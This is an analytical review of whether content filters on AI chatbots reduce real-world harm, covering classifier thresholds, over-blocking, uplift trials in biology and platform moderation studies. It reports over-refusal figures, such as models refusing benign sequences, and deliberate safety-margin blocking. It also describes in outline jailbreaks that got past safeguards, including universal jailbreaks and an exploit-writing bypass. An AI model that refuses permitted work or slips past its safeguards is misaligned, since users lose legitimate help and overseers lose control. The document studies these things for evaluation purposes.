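# Do Content Filters on AI Systems Reduce Real-World Harm? The Evidence and How to Measure It

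## How a content filter could reduce harm, and why accuracy does not settle it

A content filter on an AI system is a program that scores how harmful a request or answer is and blocks or replaces it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use filters mainly to keep people from getting help with violence, self-harm, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Separately, companies train the models themselves to decline some requests, so a user who gets a refusal may have no way to tell whether it came from the filter or the model.

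Developers usually report how many harmful requests their filters catch and how many harmless ones they block by mistake. These figures don't show whether blocking reduces assaults, suicides or attacks, because whether a blocked request prevents an injury depends on much that happens afterward. A highly accurate filter can have almost no effect on real-world harm, and in some circumstances a filter that misses half of what it should catch can prevent more harm than a nearly perfect one.

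### What happens to a request

Most systems check text at two points. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the model's answer, often while the model is still writing it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for answers. If S(y) is the risk score of an answer y and τ is the threshold, the user receives y when S(y) ≤ τ and nothing otherwise. The same rule works for requests. Lowering τ blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, so choosing the threshold is as much a policy decision as a technical one.

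Large developers combine several classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast first classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies the type of threat an answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. If the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the answer partway through until a second check has run.

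Systems respond to flagged messages in different ways. The user may see a refusal or a warning. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, often hands the request to a weaker model. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a biology question, the question goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The response can also depend on the classifier's score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a design in which an application might automatically block a high-confidence case of cyber abuse but send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. A provider may also act against the user. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them.

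### Recall, false positives and over-blocking

Suppose a system receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are truly harmful, and the filter sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, here 95 out of 100. The 999 harmless requests it blocks are false positives, and the false-positive rate is their share of all harmless requests, here 1%. Even with high recall and a low false-positive rate, fewer than one in eleven of the blocked requests was harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. The other blocks stopped harmless or helpful exchanges. This is called over-blocking, and it can itself cause harm.

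Both error rates vary with the material a filter is tested on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports on filters that Anthropic trained from written rules, gives a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from a broad multiple-choice exam and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions. A working chemist would have been wrongly blocked far more often than a school pupil. The two rates also need to be read together. In the tests in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of toxin sequences, but it also refused 37.6% of benign ones. These were the model's own refusals, not those of a separate filter, but the same two rates apply. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused essentially no sequences of either kind, so it avoided over-blocking but provided no coverage.

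Recall varies just as much. OpenAI reports 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately hard test set that mixes borderline real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten moderation systems on 68 publicly documented conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved. The commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 50%. This result does not undercut OpenAI's numbers, because these were older, general-purpose products and more than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a classifier can hardly detect without the relevant facts. But it does mean that recall on a developer's test set is weak evidence about recall on what people who intend harm type.

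Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks (requests sent to a weaker model) by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable there.

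Kumar and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable and that any attempt to let less harm through must reduce usefulness or usability. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells such filters, and its product was among those they compared. They are right about any given classifier, because harmful and harmless requests overlap in score, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. But a better classifier can reduce both. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness to attack.

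### From a blocked request to an averted incident

For a filter to prevent an injury or a death, events have to run roughly as follows.

1. Someone intends to harm themselves or other people.
2. That person asks this particular AI system for help.
3. The filter catches the request and blocks it.
4. The person gives up, or looks for the same help elsewhere: in a search engine, on a forum, from another chatbot, or from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and on which the developer therefore cannot enforce a filter.
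5. The person attempts the harm, with the help or without it.
6. The attempt succeeds or fails.

Recall describes the third step and no other. Multiplying the steps together gives a rough estimate of what the filter achieves:

**incidents averted per year = A × u × r × (1 − s) × d**

A is the number of people who would attempt the harm in a year, and u is the share of them who ask this system. The filter's recall is r. The substitution rate, s, is the share of blocked people who get equivalent help from another source, so 1 − s is the share who go without. The help would have raised the probability of success by d.

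Suppose 1,000 people attempt a harmful act in a year (A = 1,000) and 200 of them ask an AI system for help (u = 0.2). The filter blocks 95% of those who ask (r = 0.95), or 190 people, and going without help makes a person two percentage points less likely to succeed (d = 0.02). If nine in ten of those blocked find the same help elsewhere, 19 go without it, and the filter averts 0.38 incidents a year. If only two in ten find it elsewhere, 152 go without it, and the same filter averts 3.04 incidents a year.

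| Recall (r) | Substitution rate (s) | Incidents averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.396 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 3.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.60 |

The inputs are made up, and for most serious harms nobody knows A within a factor of ten, but the way the factors combine does not depend on their exact values. When s is 0.9, raising recall from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four-fifths of the filter's misses, which might take a team a year, but it averts only 0.016 more incidents. Even perfect recall would raise the first row only to 0.40. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the number of incidents averted. Where help is hard to find elsewhere and s is 0.2, a filter that catches half of harmful requests averts about four times as many incidents as the filter in the first row, and even one with 12% recall would match it.

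The same arithmetic shows that years of progress on accuracy can leave harm unchanged or worse. If a developer raises recall from 0.80 to 0.99 while improvements in freely available models raise s from 0.8 to 0.9, the number of incidents averted falls from 0.64 to about 0.40, even though every published accuracy figure goes up.

An episode from June 2026 comes close to the limiting case. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding. Anthropic's tests found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Those models included Opus 4.8, which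 now receives the requests blocked on Fable 5. For this kind of help, r is about 0.99 and s is close to 1, so the product is close to zero, and the 99% figure does not measure attacks prevented. Anthropic may still have had good reason to act, since blocking minor requests as a safety margin can make the more dangerous ones harder to reach.

Biology may be the opposite case. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that assessment is right, s was near zero for that help in August 2026, and even a crude filter was valuable. The assessment rests on tests of what the model can do, which don't show what attackers would have done with it. It also goes out of date quickly, because s rises whenever another developer releases a comparable model with looser rules. Research on social media bans and content removals offers the most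 evidence on how often blocked people go elsewhere.

### Complications in the factors

The formula needs recall per person, but developers measure recall per request or per conversation, which can give a very different figure. Someone who rephrases a request ten times against a filter with 95% recall has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer through, if each try is independent. But one answer may be of little use. OpenAI's threat model for biology, restated in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so that refusals, blocks and bans together become a real obstacle. If a person needs ten answers and loses their account the first time they are caught, their chance of getting all ten is about one in a thousand, even against a filter that catches only half of harmful requests.

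That calculation also assumes independence, and the assumption fails when someone has a good jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards before launch with more access than an outsider would have. OpenAI reports that in every round the institute found, often within hours, universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which work across many different prohibited requests. OpenAI then worked to close the ones the institute had reported. For someone with a working universal jailbreak, r is roughly zero, whatever its value on the test set.

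It is easy to count the effect of other sources twice, once in d and again in s. Researchers use the word uplift for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with other available sources. If a study measures uplift against people who have a search engine, d already accounts for the search engine, and s should cover only sources as good as the AI system. Someone who enters a small d and also counts every web page towards s will make filters look less useful than they are.

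The formula leaves out two effects. The first is deterrence. People who know that a system blocks and reports certain requests may never make them, so they won't appear in its logs. A developer who estimates u from those logs will find few would-be attackers and conclude that the filter prevents little harm, when the filter's reputation may be the reason there were so few. The second is that a block could lead someone to drop the plan entirely, which removes the whole chance of success, not just the part that the AI's help would have added.

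The other omission, which works in the opposite direction, is the harm that over-blocking causes. A person with alarming symptoms may get a worse answer, or a person in crisis may stop talking. In cybersecurity, over-blocking could increase the number of attacks, because defenders need some of the same techniques as intruders. On OpenAI's test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under a looser configuration for authorised defensive work. If a filter averts 0.38 incidents a year and wrongly blocks 100,000 requests in that time, it does net harm when more than about four in a million wrongful blocks lead to an equally serious incident, and nobody has measured that rate.

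*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a more elaborate model, which estimates risk with and without the AI assistant and takes the difference. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents that work as a way to connect test results to deployment decisions, a connection that accuracy figures alone do not provide.

### Outputs, outcomes and the counterfactual

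Developers mostly publish output measures, which are numbers about what the system said or blocked. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its flagship GPT-5.6 model, Sol, would violate its harassment policy. It also said that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. These figures are useful for running a product, but they don't show whether people were harassed or hacked less.

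An outcome measure counts what happened to people, such as assaults, suicide attempts or deaths. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between hazards, which are sources of possible harm, and harms, which are the undesired results. A filter acts on hazards. Even research on documented incidents can fail to measure harm in this sense. Le Jeune and colleagues asked how many of the incidents they studied would have been prevented by moderation systems, but they counted an incident as detected when the system flagged the conversation. They had also chosen to study damage to the company running the chatbot, which was reputational in almost 90% of cases, so a flag in their dataset mostly indicates that a company might have avoided bad publicity.

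Counting outcomes does not show whether the filter changed them. If poisonings fall by a tenth in the year after a developer tightens its filter, the cause might be the filter, a new packaging law, or chance. Finding out requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people if the filter had not been tightened. Nobody can observe that directly, so every serious study estimates it using other people or other times.

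A randomised trial creates a comparison group by random assignment. A developer might randomly give some accounts a stricter filter for borderline requests and others a looser one. With enough accounts, the two groups will be similar in everything else, including intentions that no one can measure, so a later difference in outcomes that is larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the filter.

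A natural experiment uses an event that nobody randomised. On 12 June 2026, new US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every user, and access returned on 1 July. The timing was unrelated to trends in crime or self-harm, which makes such an event attractive to researchers. But the model had been public for only three days, everyone lost access at once, and other chatbots remained available. A researcher would have to find a group that the suspension barely affected, then show that this group and the affected users would otherwise have had similar trends in harm.

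## Human trials of what AI assistance adds to dangerous work

A filter works by withholding help, so it can prevent no more harm than that help would have enabled. Suppose a person would succeed at a harmful task with probability p₁ using an unfiltered model, and with probability p₀ using only search engines, textbooks and videos. A perfect filter can at best return that person to p₀. The factor d in the formula for incidents averted is p₁ − p₀, so even with perfect recall and no substitution, the total cannot exceed A × u × d. If p₁ is no higher than p₀, the filter averts no incidents.

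Researchers can estimate p₁ and p₀ by giving some people the model and others only the internet, then counting how many in each group succeed. The difference between the two rates is the most a filter can achieve by withholding help. A filter could prevent more harm if a block makes someone abandon the plan or alerts staff who then call the police. Trials of skill are a poor guide to suicide or ordinary violence, where the person may need little expertise and a chatbot can do harm by encouraging them. Most of the trials so far concern biological weapons.

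### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

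Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Their only training was in safety and, before being assigned to groups, four hours on how to use language models. Three of the five tasks, which the researchers called the core tasks, stand in for the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

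The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring p₁ for an unfiltered system, though the models may still have declined some requests because of their training.

| Task | Internet plus models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
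| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers chose the last row as their main outcome before the trial began. Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without them. The one-sided P value is 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

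The models may still have made a difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and the experts and superforecasters surveyed beforehand had also expected many more people to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

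In the invented example from the formula, where 200 would-be attackers a year ask the system for help, a filter could prevent at most zero incidents at the trial's central estimate and about 21 at the upper end of the interval. The real maximum would be lower than 21, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, join the steps together and then do much more. If the chance of managing all that were one in ten, with or without AI, the 21 would fall to about 2. A filter on an AI system also could not have stopped the five people who succeeded with the internet alone.

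The partial results favour the models more. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. For each of the four tasks after the first, Hong and colleagues estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that the models helped people progress. Partial progress matters because a real attacker has no fixed deadline, and someone who is further along after eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

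Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* pools all five tasks and estimates that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result. For the core tasks together, the range is 0.69 to 2.4. If these ranges are right, the models of summer 2025 probably did not triple a novice's chances of success, but a modest benefit is more likely than none.

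### Larger effects on paper

Models look far more useful when the work involves no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, collaborated on the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Novices with access to models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

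The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Models raised accuracy itself from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of between three and four times. Assignment was only partly random, since ten participants alternated between having models and not having them in a fixed order. But the effect is large and appears across very different kinds of question.

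Models failed to help on only one set. Everyone working on it received the published paper that the problem was based on, and people without models scored slightly higher (0.58) than people with them (0.53). Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper turned a search problem into a reading exercise. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the comparison less reliable. If they are right about the paper, much of the help models gave on the other sets was finding the right source quickly, and a person blocked by one chatbot could most easily get that kind of help from another.

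Unlike Active Site, this study left the models' safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. They used language models and text matching to code what participants wrote about their work, and counted everyone who gave no indication of trouble with safeguards. The figure would therefore include anyone who never asked for something a safeguard should catch. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released partway through the study under a stricter safety level than its earlier models.

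Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but their design cannot support that conclusion because no group used the same models with the safeguards off. The study does show a large uplift on these tests despite whatever safeguards the products had in mid-2025. Unfiltered versions may have given an even larger uplift, in which case the safeguards had an effect that the study could not detect.

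Not every trial of written work shows such an effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two early trials, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research organisation RAND, in which models gave no significant advantage in planning biological attacks. Those trials tested much older models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a more recent and much larger trial by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants, all non-specialists, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a pre-release model or a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

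The Amazon team counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan they had already written. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria. The biological plans improved least, even though experts rated about a fifth of the model-assisted ones as containing expert-level instruction.

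### Why the results disagree

The Amazon result suggests that the difference between the findings depends on more than whether the work was done on paper or in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer. But a plan, like a laboratory workflow, can fail because of its weakest part, so a model that improves most parts may still leave the whole unworkable. Active Site's main outcome also required the same person to succeed at three tasks. Only nine people did, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the direction of the result.

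Physical work is also difficult because biologists rely partly on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people normally learn by practice, such as how to keep equipment sterile or recognise unhealthy cells by eye. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten participants who had models never uploaded a picture of their work, so the models had no images from which to identify what was going wrong.

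Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Among participants with access to the models, those who used them most were not detectably more successful at growing cells.

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had a result more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its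 favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what novices could do without that help.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed than for what it measured. While they were designing it, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio, and it repeatedly told them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 with a text interface seemed to solve this, but people then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should concentrate on how models help or hinder people at each step, because groups will usually be too small to show whether the models help overall. Deciding whether a filter is worth having still depends on the overall effect, but their approach can show why a trial came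 out as it did.

### Wrong advice and the age of the null result

An analysis of this kind changed how the Active Site result looks. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and the right method for joining them, and a model can help with both decisions entirely in text.

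In the group with models, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding made hands-on skill seem like the obstacle because it counted 56 people as having chosen the correct materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of those 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method.

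The 41% can't be taken as the rate novices in general would achieve with good advice, because nobody assigned good and bad plans at random, and the people who reached a workable plan may have been more able or more careful than the others. But it weakens the argument that beginners failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice. The models had often given them wrong advice, and participants without models did about as well on this task by searching.

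Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions much better. They expect new trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, since so many people failed at a step where all they needed was better text. But they are predicting how people will perform from tests of the advice. A novice with a correct plan still has to carry it out, and the trial's completion rates were low for virus production too.

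The null result therefore applies only to the models of mid-2025. A developer who cites it in December 2026 as evidence that biology filters have little to prevent is relying on an outdated upper limit on how much AI helps, and the current limit is probably higher. This problem is hard to avoid with laboratory trials. One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that preparing the trial took four people more than a year and that four new frontier models appeared while it ran. He suggests running such trials about twice a year. He also warns that nobody knows whether they overestimate or underestimate what happens outside the laboratory, because participants may not have learned to use the models well, while Active Site gave them a laboratory that most attackers would lack.

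Published trials of newer models have mostly gone back to assessing written plans. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither gave material uplift. Because the trial compared two models with each other, it cannot show what either adds beyond what people can find on the internet. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a large outlier. It has begun work on laboratory trials.

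Its comparison is still a good one for judging filters, because someone Beam refused could turn to another chatbot. Uplift over Kimi K3 measures what that person would lose. Active Site measured uplift over the internet, which can overstate that loss.

### Novices or trained people

Nearly all of these participants were beginners, and researchers disagree about whether they should be. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out people with substantial training. Such people can already plan an attack without AI, so including them would make it hard to separate uplift from existing ability. And most developers' safety policies are about whether a model would enable people who could not otherwise pose a serious threat. The Amazon team also left out people with no scientific background, except for the nuclear plans, because it doubted they could act on a model's instructions.

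The worry about existing ability is not a strong reason, because random assignment would give both groups the same expertise on average. The point about policy is better, but it concerns what developers have promised to check. An estimate of how much harm a filter prevents should include everyone who might misuse the model.

Chan and colleagues argue that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would gain speed and help with troubleshooting more than new basic abilities. The relative improvement may be small for well-equipped groups, but it could matter more in absolute terms because they have skilled staff and good laboratories. In the Active Site trial, beginners often could not tell that the models were wrong, which fits the argument about novices.

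The size of each group also matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people with harmful intentions ask a model for help each year, 900 of them novices and 100 trained. If the help adds one percentage point to a novice's chance of success and ten points to a trained person's, there are 9 extra successes among the novices and 10 among the trained people. A trial on novices alone would then miss more than half of what the filter could prevent. It would miss nothing if the help made no difference to trained people. None of the laboratory trials described above can distinguish between these cases.

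The boundary between the two groups is also less fixed than the dispute implies. SecureBio's scientists argue that basic laboratory technique takes weeks or months of practice, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. If so, a patient novice would soon resemble the partly trained people whom most trials exclude. The Active Site trial supports part of this, since more than half of its internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but only 12% of that group managed the virus production task.

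I find the case for testing trained people hard to rebut. The METR author calls for pilot studies now on whether AI helps teams of experts, but concedes that such studies will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

### The missing comparison

The trials above tested what an unfiltered or partly filtered model adds to other sources. The direct way to measure a filter's effect is to randomly assign people the same model with the filter on or off, give them the same tasks, and compare their results. None of these trials did this with a separate content filter, though a few came close.

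In Anthropic's own trials of planning, one group had basic internet resources and the other had the same resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. This design measures the most help Claude could add, but not how much a filter would reduce it. Gupta and colleagues list an earlier Anthropic trial, from 2024, in which 30 experts worked in three groups. It seems to have included both the ordinary Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, and it found no significant uplift. This trial is the closest to a comparison of the same model with and without a filter, but it would have tested the model's trained refusals instead. With about ten people in a group, it could have detected only a very large difference.

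OpenAI's 2024 trial used models with and without refusals, but which one participants received depended on their expertise. According to *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, the experts received a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusals, to bring out its full abilities, and the students did not. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from their expertise as easily as from the refusals.

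When the radiological plans showed material uplift, Amazon trained the model to reduce it and updated its content moderation system. In a follow-up test with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging evidence that safeguards can reduce uplift on written plans. But Amazon changed the model and the filter together, so the result cannot be credited to the filter, and falling below a threshold does not show how much the uplift shrank.

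Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, used benchmarks, which are quicker and cheaper than human trials, to try to measure how useful and how risky biology assistants remain once their safeguards have acted. Two of the six configurations he tested met his criterion for selective blocking. Both did so because of how the underlying Claude model behaved, and the added safeguards contributed no independent gain. On new questions, the share of harmless requests that triggered an intervention exceeded his limit of 20%. Mahato states explicitly that the results do not show a reduction in biological risk.

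Without the direct comparison, researchers have to estimate a filter's effect by multiplying the effect (d) measured in novices using one set of models, the filter's recall on a developer's test set, and a guess at how much users would turn to other sources. The product could be too high or too low, because a whole project may depend on one answer that the filter happens to catch or miss.

Adding a filtered group to a trial may not cost much. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so giving participants another model to use is straightforward, according to a METR publication. More groups do require more participants, and the choice of task matters. In the Active Site trial, a perfect filter could only have moved the AI group's result from 5.2% to about the internet group's 6.6%, which would have shown nothing useful about the filter. On tests like those of Zhang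 and colleagues, where models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a filtered group could score anywhere between those figures. The closer its score was to 5%, the more of the uplift the filter would have removed.

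## Experiments on blocking, hiding and warning on online platforms

The trials of AI assistance did not compare people who encounter a filter with people who don't, which is the most important comparison for judging a filter. Researchers have made that comparison on social media and pornography sites, where classifiers have removed posts and flagged searches for years. Their studies are the closest anyone has come to testing how blocking affects behaviour, although none tested a chatbot's safety filter and most measured what people did next on the same site.

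### Facebook comments on either side of a cutoff

Facebook uses a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from readers unless they change their settings to show everything. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used these thresholds to estimate how moderation changes what people write afterwards. The data covered 412 million public comments from adult US users between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

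People whose comments Facebook deleted break the rules more often anyway, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. A threshold comparison, also called regression discontinuity, avoids this problem.

1. Take comments that scored slightly below the cutoff and comments that scored slightly above it. Such a small difference in score says almost nothing about the authors, so the two groups should be alike.
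2. Count how many violations the authors in each group commit over the following weeks, and find the difference.
3. Find the difference in how often Facebook deleted the comments. It won't be 100 percentage points, because users report some comments below the cutoff and other systems spare some above it.
4. Divide the first difference by the second.

**effect of deletion = (later violations just above − later violations just below) ÷ (share deleted just above − share deleted just below)**

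Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the cutoff and 70% of comments just above it. Suppose also that authors just below the cutoff go on to commit an average of 0.24 violations each, and authors just above it 0.18. Dividing the 0.06 drop in violations by the 0.5 increase in the deletion rate gives an effect of 0.12 fewer violations per deletion.

Few comments fall exactly at the cutoff, so researchers use a band around it and give the nearest comments the most weight. A wider band provides more data but makes the two groups less alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked that scores did not cluster just below the cutoff, as they might if people could adjust their wording to avoid deletion. They also confirmed that commenters on both sides of the cutoff had behaved similarly beforehand.

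For commenters with no recent violations, deletion reduced by an average of 0.117 the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted over seven days (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151). Commenters just below the cutoff averaged 0.23, so the number fell by about half. Part of the reason is that people posted about 4.6 fewer comments, from an average of 13. But over 28 days the drop in commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the drop in violations was 0.192 (0.092 to 0.291). People seem to have gone back to commenting but broken the rules less.

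Deleting comments also changed other people's behaviour. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion led to 0.95 fewer violations afterwards (0.30 to 1.59), compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the cutoff. Excluding the original author barely changed the estimate. Estimates for longer threads were too uncertain to show an effect. Hiding comments had small, statistically insignificant effects on both threads and authors.

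These results apply only to comments near the cutoffs. Facebook deletes most comments that score far above the upper cutoff, which leaves no similar undeleted comments for comparison. A blunt, serious threat would probably score that high, so the study cannot measure the effect of deleting it. If a developer used the same method on a chatbot's classifier, it would estimate the effect of blocking borderline requests but not the most alarming ones.

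At the upper cutoff, the study also compares deleting a comment with hiding it, so it may understate the effect of deleting a comment rather than leaving it alone. A more serious problem is that the outcome is Facebook's own count of violations, so someone who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier misses would appear to have reformed. The study did not measure offline harm, which Facebook says the policy is meant to prevent.

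### Hiding toxic posts from readers

When Facebook deletes a comment, it both protects readers and warns the author. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by changing only what readers saw. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen participants, without telling them. It hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means that roughly three in ten human raters would call the text toxic.

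Over six weeks, the extension hid about 7% of posts and comments and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. People's own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter (with a plausible range of about 10% to 40%), but there was no significant change on YouTube. People may have been copying the tone around them, or they may have had fewer hostile posts to reply to. If it was the second, the improvement would disappear as soon as the hiding stopped.

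The experiment also gives an early hint that hiding toxic content shifts people's time to other sites. The estimates for the three platforms add up to about 2.3 fewer minutes a day, while people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 similar sites where the extension hid nothing. About four-fifths of the lost time therefore seems to have moved to those sites, but both figures are imprecise, and neither measures how much toxic content people saw there.

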